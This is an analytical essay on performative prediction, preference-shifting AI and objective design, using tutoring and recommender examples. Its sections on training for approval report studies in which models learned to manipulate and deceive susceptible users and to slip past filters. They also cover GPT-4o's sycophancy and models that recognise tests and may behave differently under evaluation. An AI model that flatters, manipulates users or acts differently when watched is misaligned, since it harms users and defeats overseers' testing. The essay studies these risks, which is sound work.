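Public forecasts can produce their own evidence, as the learned society's belief about students did, but they can also make themselves wrong. When a traffic service reports that a road is clear, drivers switch to it and it fills up. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any economic forecast with enough authority would change what people did and so prove wrong. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) describes how two papers from 1954 tried to answer him.

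### Forecasts that come true after people hear them

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, distinguished private predictions, which nobody acts on, from public ones, which can change events. Suppose farmers plant more potatoes when they expect a high price, and a bigger crop lowers the price. If they expect P euros a sack, the harvest sells for

p = 30 − 0.5P.

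Without a published forecast, the farmers expect a price of 26 euros, and an economist can correctly predict 17 if she keeps her forecast private. If she publishes 17, they plant less and the price is 21.5. If she publishes 20, the price is 20, because 20 is a fixed point of the farmers' response to her forecast.

Herbert Simon's paper of the same year dealt with election polls, which can draw voters to the leading candidate or to the underdog. A party's actual vote cannot fall below a forecast of 0 per cent or exceed a forecast of 100 per cent. If the result changes without jumps as the forecast rises from 0 to 100, at least one forecast in that range must be exactly right. Both papers used a general version of this argument, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which requires the outcome to be bounded and to change continuously with the forecast.

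In the bar problem, 100 people would each enjoy the evening only if fewer than sixty come. If they all believe a forecast of 59, they all go, and if they all believe a forecast of 60, they all stay at home. No single public forecast can be right, because attendance does not change continuously with the forecast. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that forecasters can manage without continuity if they randomise. Suppose the bar announces 59 on about six nights in ten and 60 on the rest. Attendance and the forecasts then both average a little over 59.

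This is correct only on average, since every forecast is off by at least 41 people. Perdomo proves that an algorithm can find forecasts that pass much stricter tests, often with no more data than ordinary machine learning needs. He also proves that such forecasts can explain none of the variation in outcomes. Someone who reads "about sixty" every day learns nothing about whether the bar will be packed or empty.

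Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster of 1954 has to know a great deal, including how far people will believe her. If half the farmers ignore the economist and go on expecting 26 euros, a published forecast of 20 euros leads to a price of 18.5, and the correct forecast is 18.8. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it rests on a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still held that most self-defeating forecasts have at least one correct version. The two claims are compatible, but knowing that a correct forecast probably exists does not give an economist enough information to publish one.

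There may also be more than one correct forecast. Palacio-Vera calls people who do the opposite of what they expect from others "hermits" and people who do the same "trackers". Drivers avoiding traffic are hermits, while depositors in a bank run are trackers. If depositors believe whatever forecast they hear, either "nobody will withdraw money tomorrow" or "everybody will withdraw money tomorrow" can come true. A forecaster who aims only for accuracy has no reason to prefer the first, even though the second ruins the bank.

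### Stable and optimal models

Standard machine learning theory assumes that a model's predictions do not affect the data. A bank breaks this assumption when it predicts that a borrower is likely to default and therefore charges her a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, built a theory for such cases. They write θ for a model's settings and D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once people use the model. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on one item of data, z. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data it produces:

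PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the data that this one produces. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower performative risk, which is measured for each model on the data that it produces itself. An engineer can check stability by collecting data while the model is in use and seeing whether a new model fits that data better. Checking optimality would require knowing what data the other models would have produced.

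Engineers usually respond to changing data by retraining. They fit a model, put it to use, collect new data and fit again. A stable model is a fixed point of this procedure, because fitting it to its own data returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε, the sensitivity, limits how far the data can move when the model's settings change by one unit. γ measures how sharply the loss rises as the settings move away from the best fit, and β measures how strongly a change in the data or the settings changes the slope of the loss. The condition therefore ensures that when the settings change, the resulting shift in the data moves the best fit by a smaller amount.

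If the condition fails, retraining may never settle. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least ½ and 1 whenever it is lower. Retraining then produces forecasts of 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, much as the liar sentence alternates between true and false.

### Predicting a morning run

Imagine a fitness app that forecasts the chance that a man will go for a run the next morning, and shows him the forecast. A high number encourages him and a low one puts him off. If the app forecasts t, his actual chance of running is

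0.2 + 0.6t.

The app starts with a forecast of 0, and he runs on 20 per cent of mornings. Its engineers retrain it to forecast 0.2, and he then runs on 32 per cent of mornings. The next two forecasts are 0.32 and 0.392, and later forecasts approach 0.5. For squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1. Here ε is 0.6, and each retraining multiplies the forecast's distance from 0.5 by 0.6.

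At 0.5 the forecast is perfectly honest, because he does run on half of all mornings. But its average squared error is 0.25, and no other forecast does worse. For a forecast of t, the average error is

0.2 + 0.2t − 0.2t²,

which is 0.20 when t is either 0 or 1. If the app forecasts 0, he runs on one morning in five, and if it forecasts 1, he runs on four in five. Each forecast is dishonest by 20 percentage points, but his behaviour has become easier to predict, and the gain outweighs the dishonesty. An app that exploits its influence on him therefore gets a better score than one that reports his chances correctly. The score is also the same whether it turns him into a regular runner or keeps him on the sofa.

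Retraining does not find these better-scoring forecasts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain why by distinguishing learning, which fits the data as they are, from steering, which moves the data to where they are easier to fit. If the engineers test a forecast of 1 on data collected while the app was forecasting 0.5, its error is 0.5, twice that of the current forecast. The error falls to 0.20 only after the man has seen the new forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because a stable model never produces data that count against it.

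A system that measures the result after each trial-and-error adjustment can end up steering the man's habits without anyone intending it. If it starts at 0.45, small reductions lower the error and it drifts to 0, but if it starts at 0.55, it drifts to 1. His habits would then depend on the starting value the engineers happened to choose.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) showed that when people respond strongly enough that ε exceeds γ/(2β), the stable model can be the worst one available, even though retraining still converges to it. For the app, that threshold is 0.5. If the app had less influence, and the man's chance of running were 0.3 + 0.4t, retraining would again settle at 0.5 with an error of 0.25, but forecasting 0 or 1 would give an error of 0.30, so the honest forecast would also be the most accurate.

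Perdomo and colleagues proved a limit on how far apart stable and optimal models can be. In the app example, where the response is 0.6t, that limit is 1.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it rules out nothing. They also tested retraining in a simulation based on real credit records, but they programmed the borrowers' reactions. Measuring the app's 0.6 would require showing different forecasts to real people and counting how often they ran.

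The choice of training procedure thus affects whether a system has an incentive to steer people. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) recommends considering procedures that hold people's response fixed while choosing the forecast, as retraining does. The resulting forecasts are honest, and the procedure does not select among several honest forecasts to serve a goal. They still influence people, since the man with the app runs more often at 0.5 than he did at 0. Which honest forecast training reaches can depend on where it began, as it did for the sentences that count their own letters, so in a bank run the starting point could determine whether depositors keep their savings.

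### Preferences that a machine can change

The running example takes for granted what counts as success, but people's own standards often change as well. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later tells it to forget that and order her a burger. The assistant has to decide which request to follow, and the decision is harder if the assistant itself talked her out of worrying about her health.

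Researchers normally describe the task of such a machine with a set of states and actions, rules for how actions change the state, and a reward function that scores each step. Carroll and colleagues add the person's "cognitive state", which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions and which the machine's actions can change. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, so the same step can score well under one cognitive state and badly under another.

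In their main example, a machine can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob as he is now scores the first theory at −100, but once converted he scores each later one at +100. If doing nothing scores 0, showing him theories scores a total of 0 after two steps, 100 after three and 800 after ten. A machine that maximises his satisfaction as he feels it at each moment will therefore convert him if it plans for at least three steps.

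Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards for what the machine should maximise:

| Standard | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | It can pay to turn people into someone easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | It can lock in early views, and may still change the person |
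| Natural shifts | The person as they would have developed without the machine | It gives up on improving that development, and may still change the person |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, with no influence on how their preferences develop | Often only doing nothing is allowed |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for one step ahead | Quick forms of influence still pay, and the machine can do less |
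| Privileged reward | One version of the person, treated as correct | Somebody has to choose that version, and the machine may still lead the person away from it |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every version the person could become | One dissenting version may block everything except doing nothing |

Initial reward can still favor actions that change a person's preferences. This weakness is the least obvious, since a machine that ignores all later preferences seems to have no reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues borrow a counterexample from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. His assistant encourages him, and he becomes a poet who hates being one. Judged by his original ambition, this is a success, so a machine that still follows that ambition will keep encouraging him. The natural-shifts standard fails in the same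 way, because without the machine he would have gone on wanting to be a poet.

An objective based on what people want at the start can also trap them in those preferences. If a therapy chatbot learns what Charlie wants while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, it will encourage those patterns, even though he might have come to question them on his own. Asking him again every few months may not help, because by then he may approve of what the chatbot has done to him.

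A machine that plans only one step ahead cannot carry out a long campaign to change someone, but it may be able to change them in one step. Suppose a site usually gets two clicks a day from a reader. A misleading headline brings in three today but only one on each later day, because the reader trusts the site less. A system that counts only today's clicks will choose the misleading headline. Over three days, however, that headline brings in 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 clicks, while an honest one brings in 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. Planning over a longer horizon removes the incentive to use clickbait but gives the system an incentive to convert Bob. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

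Their own proposal, the last in the table, allows influence if every version of the person rates the result at least as highly as having no machine. A reminder about a dentist's appointment might pass, because both Bob and the conspiracy theorist he could become want healthy teeth. Showing Bob conspiracy theories fails, because the present Bob objects. The safeguard is sensible, but it would also stop a machine from helping an addict to quit if one possible version of him would rather keep using.

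For second-order cybernetics, the most important point is that the same mathematics can describe good and bad influence. Imagine that the machine plays Bob string quartets instead of conspiracy theories, and that he hates them at first but later loves them. The numbers could stay the same, but many people would be grateful to the machine. Carroll and colleagues accept that the formal structure alone may sometimes not be enough to identify the right standard. Adding Bob's state of mind to the model does not solve this, because someone outside the model still has to judge whether the change is legitimate. Adding the occupants to the thermostat's diagram likewise left out whoever chose the variables.

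Defining influence involves a similar choice. Carroll and colleagues measure it against what would happen if the machine did nothing. That baseline is clear for an app that the man can delete, but less clear for a news feed, which has to show posts in some order. Showing the newest posts first favours people who post often, so treating that order as "doing nothing" is already a decision about what readers should see.

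Carroll and colleagues raise another difficulty for robust delegation, since a machine can respect the goals of the person who gives it a task and still change those goals.

### Training on approval

Carroll and colleagues argue that common training methods resemble the standards that let a system influence people the most. A recommender system trained on clicks uses something like real-time reward, because each click comes from the person as the system has shaped them so far. Language models usually learn from people who compare finished answers, which resembles final reward. The model can then earn more reward by flattering the judge, sounding authoritative or leaving out awkward information. These arguments concern incentives, and researchers have begun to test what training produces.

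Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to get good ratings from users in settings such as therapy-style conversations and trip booking. Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings. The trained models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users who rewarded this behaviour. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the trained models learned to identify them and behave properly with everyone else.

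This behaviour is hard to detect. If a model manipulates only the 2 per cent of users who are susceptible, an inspector who reads fifty randomly chosen conversations has a 36 per cent chance (0.98⁵⁰) of seeing no manipulation. Williams and Carroll also tried safety training and using another language model to filter out bad answers. These measures helped in some settings but in others led to subtler manipulation that got past the filter.

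Williams and Carroll simulated the users and decided in advance that some would reward manipulation. The experiment therefore shows what training can find when such users exist, but not how many real people are like them.

*Moloch's Bargain* (2025), a later study by Batu El and James Zou, found a similar pattern when models competed for the approval of simulated audiences. In a simulated market, training raised sales by 6.3 per cent and deceptive marketing by 14 per cent. In simulated elections, it raised vote share by 4.9 per cent and disinformation by 22.3 per cent. Although the customers and voters were artificial, here too winning more of the audience's approval did not mean serving its interests better.

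Something like this happened outside the laboratory when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The model became excessively agreeable. It validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, so OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

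The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway, and later called this the wrong decision. None of the tests it used to approve launches was specifically for sycophancy. This account comes from OpenAI, and outsiders cannot check how much the ratings contributed. Still, the company had little reason to invent a story in which it overruled its own testers.

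### What flattery does to a quarrel

Ratings can show that people like flattery, but not how it affects them. Myra Cheng and colleagues tested its effects in two experiments with 1,604 participants, reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). In one, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read an AI's response. In the other, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Each participant was randomly assigned to a sycophantic model, which took their side, or to one that did not.

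Participants who got the sycophantic model were 28 per cent less willing to repair the conflict in the imagined case and 10 per cent less willing in the live one. They also trusted the model more, rated its answers more highly and were more likely to say they would use it again. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the model may have narrowed people's attention to their own side, since it mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. They describe this part of the analysis as exploratory.

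The live result is closer to ordinary life but smaller. Both experiments measured what people said they would do right after reading or chatting, so nobody knows how many apologies the flattery prevented. But the effects are awkward for anyone who trains a model on ratings or return visits, because the answers that made people less willing to reconcile also earned higher scores.

Suppose a woman complains to a chatbot that her flatmate never washes up. The chatbot agrees that the flatmate is selfish. The woman gives it a thumbs-up and decides not to talk to the flatmate. The flatmate has to live with the result, but she took no part in the conversation and gives no rating. Each of the eight standards would also leave her out unless someone extended it to cover more than one person.

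### Reordering a feed

For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) built a browser extension that rearranged posts on X as users opened their feeds. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or support for undemocratic practices. For ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign, the extension moved such posts down for some of the 1,256 participants, moved them up for others, and left a comparison group's feeds unchanged.

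Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100. Seeing less of this material made them about two points warmer, and seeing more made them about two points colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare two points with roughly three years of change in the American population. Two points is a small change on this scale, so the comparison makes the effect sound larger than it may be for any one reader. A small average effect can still matter if millions of people use the feed.

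The ten days were too short to show whether the change lasts. The researchers also chose the ordering themselves, so the result shows that a ranking can alter how people feel about their opponents, but not that X's own objective does so. The experiment does answer one possible objection to Carroll and colleagues, that preferences are too deep-seated for software to move, because the participants' feelings changed without anyone arguing with them or asking them to reconsider anything.

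If X retrained its ranking on the clicks of people whose feelings had shifted, the new clicks would partly reflect the old ranking. An analyst who did not know this might take the new clicks as evidence of what people had wanted all along. She would be making the same mistake as an engineer who reads the 0.5 in the running example as a fact about the man.

### Models that recognise a test

Developers test a model before release to predict how it will behave in use. If the model responds differently when it detects a test, that prediction is unreliable, much as an anthropologist's count of quarrels is unreliable if villagers quarrel less in front of her.

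In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to identify which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets came from tests and which came from ordinary use. The score was the probability of rating a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen example of ordinary use, so guessing would score 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92.

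The researchers asked the models whether they were being tested, so these scores measure the ability to detect a test, not how often models raise the possibility unprompted. Anthropic, the developer of Claude Sonnet 4.5, reported that the model, released in September 2025, said it suspected a test in about 13 per cent of transcripts from an automated audit. This figure excludes cases where the model detected a test without saying so. Newer models have since replaced both systems.

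A model's recognition of tests matters only if it changes the model's behaviour. Suppose a model gives harmful answers in 1 per cent of the conversations it classifies as tests and 10 per cent of those it classifies as real. If it correctly classifies 80 per cent of tests, the testers will measure a rate of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 per cent. If it mistakes 10 per cent of real conversations for tests, the rate in real use is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.1 per cent, more than three times as high.

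As with the thermometer in the cup, someone who knew all these numbers could correct the measurement, but the testers usually don't know them. Researchers also publish their tests and descriptions of them, and this material can end up in the text that later models learn from. It can then change those models, so the correction may go out of date.

### Models that help to build models

The people who set objectives for AI systems also use those systems in their own work. *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025) describes an August 2025 survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers. They said they used Claude in about 60 per cent of their work and estimated that it made them 50 per cent more productive. Their estimates for a year earlier were 28 and 20 per cent. The survey is more than a year old, and the share of work involving Claude has probably grown since.

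These figures describe how much of the work involved Claude, not how much Claude did alone. Most respondents thought they could fully hand over no more than a fifth of their work. They were also employees rating their own company's product from memory.

People can badly misjudge how much a tool helps them. In a randomised trial that the research organisation METR published in July 2025, sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, with AI tools allowed on some and forbidden on others. Afterwards they believed that the tools had made them about 20 per cent faster, but they had taken 19 per cent longer when the tools were allowed. The trial used tools from early 2025 and is little evidence of what later tools can do. Still, it shows that programmers can be wrong about whether a tool helped at all, so a company that wants to know how much its models contribute to the work needs a record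 of tasks and times.

The share matters because a developer's judgement is part of the training loop. If an engineer asks a model to write the tests for its successor and summarise the results, the model's omissions influence which faults she looks for. Suppose the tests contain twenty faults and an independent reviewer finds sixteen. A second copy of the same model may find far fewer, because it tends to miss the same faults as the first.

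Her standards may change too. After a year of reading a model's clear, confident summaries, she may start to see clarity and confidence as signs of good work and reward them in the next model. That model would then score well with her partly because the earlier one had changed her standards. The surveys and trials so far have collected developers' estimates of how much time the tools save, which would not reveal such a change.

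## What a designer inside the loop can do

A developer who knows her system will change its users, and perhaps her own standards too, still has to give it an objective. She can't always solve the problem by forbidding influence, because some systems exist to change what people want. Carroll and colleagues give educational assistants as an example. A school that buys a geometry tutoring program hopes its pupils will like geometry more by the end of the year.

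Suppose the program teaches twelve-year-old Maya and can fill ten lessons with star quizzes, puzzles or proofs. She rates each lesson from 1 to 5. Star quizzes are easy questions with a burst of stars for every right answer. She gives the first one a 2, but it hooks her, and she gives each later one a 5. She gives every puzzle lesson a 3. She gives the first four proof lessons a 1, then sees the point of proofs and gives the rest a 5. Over ten lessons, star quizzes total 2 + 9 × 5 = 47, proofs 34 and puzzles 30, so a program that maximises her ratings will choose star quizzes, although her teacher would have chosen proofs.

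### Removing the incentive

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call parts of the world "delicate" if designers can't write a good reward for them and a system could easily damage them by controlling them on purpose. They suggest a person's political beliefs as an example. They try to make sure that the system gains nothing by changing a person's beliefs or tastes, rather than specifying which ones are desirable.

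The designer first draws a diagram of causes, with arrows running from the program's action through its effects to its reward. A star quiz affects Maya's ratings along two paths. The first is through how much she enjoys the quiz, and the second is through a change in her taste that raises her later ratings. The designer cuts the second path. The program then evaluates each plan by calculating the reward as if her tastes were what they would have been under a default course of action. If the default leaves them as they are today, ten star quizzes count for 20, ten puzzles for 30 and ten proofs for 10, so the program sets puzzles.

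In a toy example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1 and the short path a reward of 10, but a person is standing on the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the water. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates as if the person will stay put, and takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short path. In the same way, if Maya's sister got her interested in proofs, the program would start setting them.

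Path-specific objectives had their best result in a simulated news recommender whose users grow fonder of whatever topics they see. The method slowed the drift in users' preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy. It did not stop the drift, some of which occurred even when the recommender chose at random. Farquhar and colleagues explain that removing the incentive is safe only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. They think this is hard to prove. Maya's tastes are not stable, because a single star quiz set by accident would hook her, and the program would then cater to her new taste.

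A worse problem for a tutor is that the method discourages proofs as firmly as it discourages stars. The designer could get round this by declaring Maya's taste for stars delicate and her taste for proofs open to influence. Proofs would then count for 34, puzzles for 30 and star quizzes for 20. The program would do what the teacher wanted, but only because the designer had already decided which of Maya's tastes it might change. Farquhar and colleagues made a similar decision in their simulation, treating users' preferences as delicate but their loyalty to the platform as open to influence. They acknowledge that deciding what is delicate is "a complicated ethical decision".

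A related approach allows some changes in users' preferences and penalises the system for the rest. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained a model on records of what users had seen and chosen, to forecast how users' preferences would develop under a new recommender before its release. The designer then names some "safe shifts". The researchers used two: no change at all, and the change that would happen if users received random recommendations, which they called natural. The recommender maximises the sum of three scores, which rate its choices against users' current preferences, their initial preferences and the preferences they would have developed naturally.

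In the simulation, a recommender trained only for long-term engagement scored 7.49 on engagement and 6.33 on the sum. The penalised one scored 5.28 and 16.05. Its higher sum is unsurprising, since it was maximising that sum, and its engagement was about 30 per cent lower. More encouragingly, the method still scored 15.52 on the sum when it had to learn from past records instead of practising on the users themselves. However, the users were simulated, and the researchers had built the simulation to reward manipulating them.

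For a tutor, much depends on which baseline counts as natural. If it is a term without the program, Maya's tastes stay as they were. If it is a term of random lessons, as in the study, she will probably come across a star quiz early and get hooked, so her "natural" taste will soon favour stars too.

| Ten lessons of | Her actual ratings | Tastes held fixed | Sum of three scores, baseline of no lessons | Sum of three scores, baseline of random lessons |
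|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star quizzes | 47 | 20 | 87 | 108 |
| Puzzles | 30 | 30 | 90 | 90 |
| Proofs | 34 | 10 | 54 | 58 |

The penalised program sets puzzles with the first baseline and star quizzes with the second, and proofs come last both times. Carroll and colleagues accept that the penalty will fall on some harmless changes because their lists of safe shifts are incomplete. In a school, the penalty also falls on the change the school is paying for.

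### Leaving the objective open

Another response is to leave the objective unstated and have the machine infer it from a person's actions. In an assistance game, the person and the machine share a reward, but at the start only the person knows what earns it. Suppose the program assigns equal probability to Maya wanting to pass a test and to her wanting to understand geometry. Pupils who want to understand ask why a rule works in six lessons out of ten, and pupils who only want to pass ask in two. If Maya asks why a rule works, the probability that she wants to understand rises to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. While the program remains unsure, it has a reason to ask her what she wants. It has no reason to flatter her, because its reward depends on what she wants and not on the rating she gives.

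Earlier researchers had solved games of this kind only with fewer than twenty possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built a much larger one in Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. The person sees a blueprint of a house, while the assistant sees only what the person does and must infer which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible structures to help build. A standard trial-and-error algorithm hardly helped, perhaps because it had to learn to guess the goal and to act on its guess at the same time. AssistanceZero separates the two tasks. A neural network predicts the finished house and the person's next moves, and a search procedure like those in game-playing programs uses these predictions to plan.

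A simulated builder working on a house placed or broke blocks 245 times alone, 241 times with an assistant trained to imitate a human expert, and 179 times with AssistanceZero, which built about a quarter of the house. Real participants rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the assistant trained by imitation and 4.0 for a human expert. AssistanceZero also learned from corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

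Saving the user effort is a good measure for builders but a bad one for pupils, since a program that wrote a quarter of Maya's proofs would not have helped her learn. Laidlaw and colleagues noticed a related danger in one of their own experiments. An assistant rewarded only for its own moves might stop the person from acting so that it can make the moves itself. A designer could avoid both problems by defining the shared goal as what Maya can do without help.

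The assumption that the goal is fixed before the first move is harder to avoid. A blueprint stays the same whatever the assistant builds, but Maya's lessons change what she wants. The program can't represent a change of mind, so if she asks for stars in December, it will treat her request as better evidence of what she wanted in September. A designer could let the goal vary, but she would then have to decide whether the program should serve what Maya wanted in September or what she wants in December. The proposed version for language models makes the same assumption. Its tasks would come from a compiled dataset, and a second language model would judge whether the assistant had completed them.

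### Setting goals in conversation

If observers supply the "purpose for" a system, as Pask held, a pupil and a teacher who disagree about a tutor's purpose need a way to agree on one. Conversation theory, which Pask developed in the 1970s with Bernard Scott and others, describes how two people can reach an agreement that an onlooker can check. A teacher and a pupil each have their own version of a topic and compare the two by asking how and why. Maya might show how to bisect an angle and then explain why the method works.

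Pask asked for teach-back as proof of agreement, rather than accepting "yes, I understand." In teach-back, the pupil explains the topic to the teacher in her own words and, where possible, puts it into practice. If her version differs from the teacher's, the conversation continues until it reaches a kind of fixed point, where another round of explaining would change neither version.

Pask and Scott reported the theory's most striking result in *Learning Strategies and Individual Competence* (1972). Some students preferred to learn step by step, and others to start from an overview. They studied an invented classification of animals, using material that either suited their preference or clashed with it. Those with suitable material answered most of the test questions correctly, while the others generally scored less than half. The samples were small, and the experiment measured how well people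 learned a topic, not whether they agreed on an aim.

A designer could still use teach-back for aims. The program would display its estimate of Maya's goal, and she would correct it. Then she would explain to her teacher what the program is doing and why. Suppose she says the stars show how well she is doing, and the teacher tells her they are there to make the quizzes hard to put down. She may well ask him to turn them off. Teach-back can expose influence that works only while the person misunderstands it, which a rating of 5 cannot reveal.

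The conversation can also cover changes that haven't happened yet. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people express preferences about how their own preferences change, which their formal model allows only indirectly. In September, Maya might say she would like to become someone who enjoys proofs and would hate to become someone who can't stop playing quizzes.

But she might also say that proofs are boring and she never wants to like them. She can't yet explain what is good about them, so a program that required her informed agreement would never teach them. Once star quizzes have hooked her, though, she could explain exactly how they work and ask for more. Teach-back tests whether two parties understand each other, and people can fully understand an influence after it has changed what they approve of. Teachers often ask children to take a subject's value on trust, and someone other than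 the child has to judge when that is reasonable.

Recent work on "bidirectional" alignment also treats adjustment as mutual. *Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025), which takes the term from a review by Hua Shen and colleagues, divides the use of an AI system into three kinds of agreement. The user and the system agree on what the system should do and how it should do it, and the user then has to be able to check the result. Agreeing on what to do is bidirectional because the system may have to teach the user what it can do. Someone who asks for "a TODO app", for instance, might get back a specification to correct. Maya's program could similarly propose ten lessons that end with a proof she writes alone, and she or her teacher could amend the plan.

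Terry and colleagues illustrate their framework with existing systems but don't measure whether using it gets people what they want. They are also rather trusting about how users adapt. If Maya learns that the program marks short answers well and long ones badly, she may start writing short answers. The misunderstandings would disappear from the log because she had adapted to a fault in the program. Somebody still has to decide whether the user or the program should change, because calling the process bidirectional doesn't settle that.

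### Agreeing on norms

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target because people construct them from their reasons and values, and because they vary with context and over time. A system should instead meet standards that suit its social role, and everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards. A tutoring program might have to teach the subject, explain its methods and leave pupils able to work without it. The program would then use Maya's ratings as evidence about how the lessons went, rather than trying to maximise them.

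Developers already work partly in this way, according to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues. The people who grade language models' answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, which means applying a standard, even though developers call it a preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also cite *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), by Saffron Huang and others, which is probably the best practical result so far. About a thousand Americans proposed principles and voted on them. A model trained on the resulting principles showed less social bias than one trained on the developer's own, and did about as well on other tests. The public can therefore write rules that developers can use, though the study did not examine whether the model changed what its users wanted.

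Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn against simply counting votes. In some cases they would give a veto, or extra weight, to the people a decision affects most. Suppose 240 of 300 pupils vote to keep star quizzes, and the other 60 have been losing sleep over them. The majority vote would keep the quizzes. The 60 could end them with a veto, but someone would first have to decide that losing sleep justifies a veto and loving stars does not.

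*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) keeps the ideal of principles that people with different values would accept after fair deliberation. Because working out what they would accept is seldom possible in real situations, it recommends approximations that balance accuracy against effort. If Maya asks for the answer to question 7 at nine in the evening, the program could follow a standing rule to offer a hint first. If she asks to double her hours, it could refer the request to a teacher.

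This division of labour is sensible, but the target of the approximation can change. After a year with the tutor, pupils and parents may accept a rule they would have rejected at the start. The designer then has to choose between this year's agreement and last year's, much as she had to choose between the two Mayas.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues come close to the central question when they describe a good assistant as one that lets a person's values grow through acceptable kinds of exploration, reflection or even drift, without manipulating that person. But the school needs to know which kinds are acceptable. They say it isn't obvious how to separate legitimate from illegitimate changes, and leave society to decide the standards. Negotiating them at least makes clear who is choosing, while a causal diagram or a baseline can hide the choice in a technical setting. But negotiation works less well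 for Maya than for adults, because other people will do most of her negotiating.

### Whether second-order cybernetics helps with the choice

Von Foerster would have called this an undecidable question and held whoever answers it responsible for the answer. That is useful up to a point, because the school can no longer attribute its choice of star quizzes to the pupils' ratings. But the school would be just as responsible if it chose proofs, so responsibility alone is no reason to prefer proofs.

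His advice to increase the number of choices offers more guidance. If Maya learns to write proofs, she can still do quizzes, but if she gets hooked on quizzes, she may lose patience with proofs. The advice therefore seems to favour proofs, but the number of choices depends on who lists them. An hour of proofs every evening takes an hour away from football, which the school may have left off its list.

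Recent work that includes the evaluator has the same limit. In *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) studies how models, people and institutions shape values together, and wants evaluation to reveal those values instead of prescribing them. She found that LaMDA, a Google language model from 2022, gave different answers about the family depending on whether the question used "important" or "unimportant", so whoever writes the question influences the result.

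A school could apply this by asking Maya both what she enjoyed and what she found hard to stop. The two answers might show that the program serves its maker's interest in long sessions better than her teacher's interest in geometry. Johnson's approach can reveal such a conflict, but it doesn't settle whose values the program ought to serve.

The most distinctive contribution of second-order cybernetics is to include the designer in the system being described. Each of the other approaches gives her a decision to make, such as marking a taste as delicate, picking a baseline, compiling the tasks or inviting the panel, and then mostly leaves her out of the description. But the program's reports may change her standards too, and with them the baseline she picks the following year.

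She can guard against this in fairly ordinary ways. Before the launch, she and the school can write down which changes in pupils they hope for, which they would consider harmful, and who made the list. At the end of the year, teachers who have never used the program can check the pupils against the list. They might switch the program off for a month and see who still does geometry by choice. The designer may have good reasons to revise the list by then, but she should explain them to the pupils and their parents.

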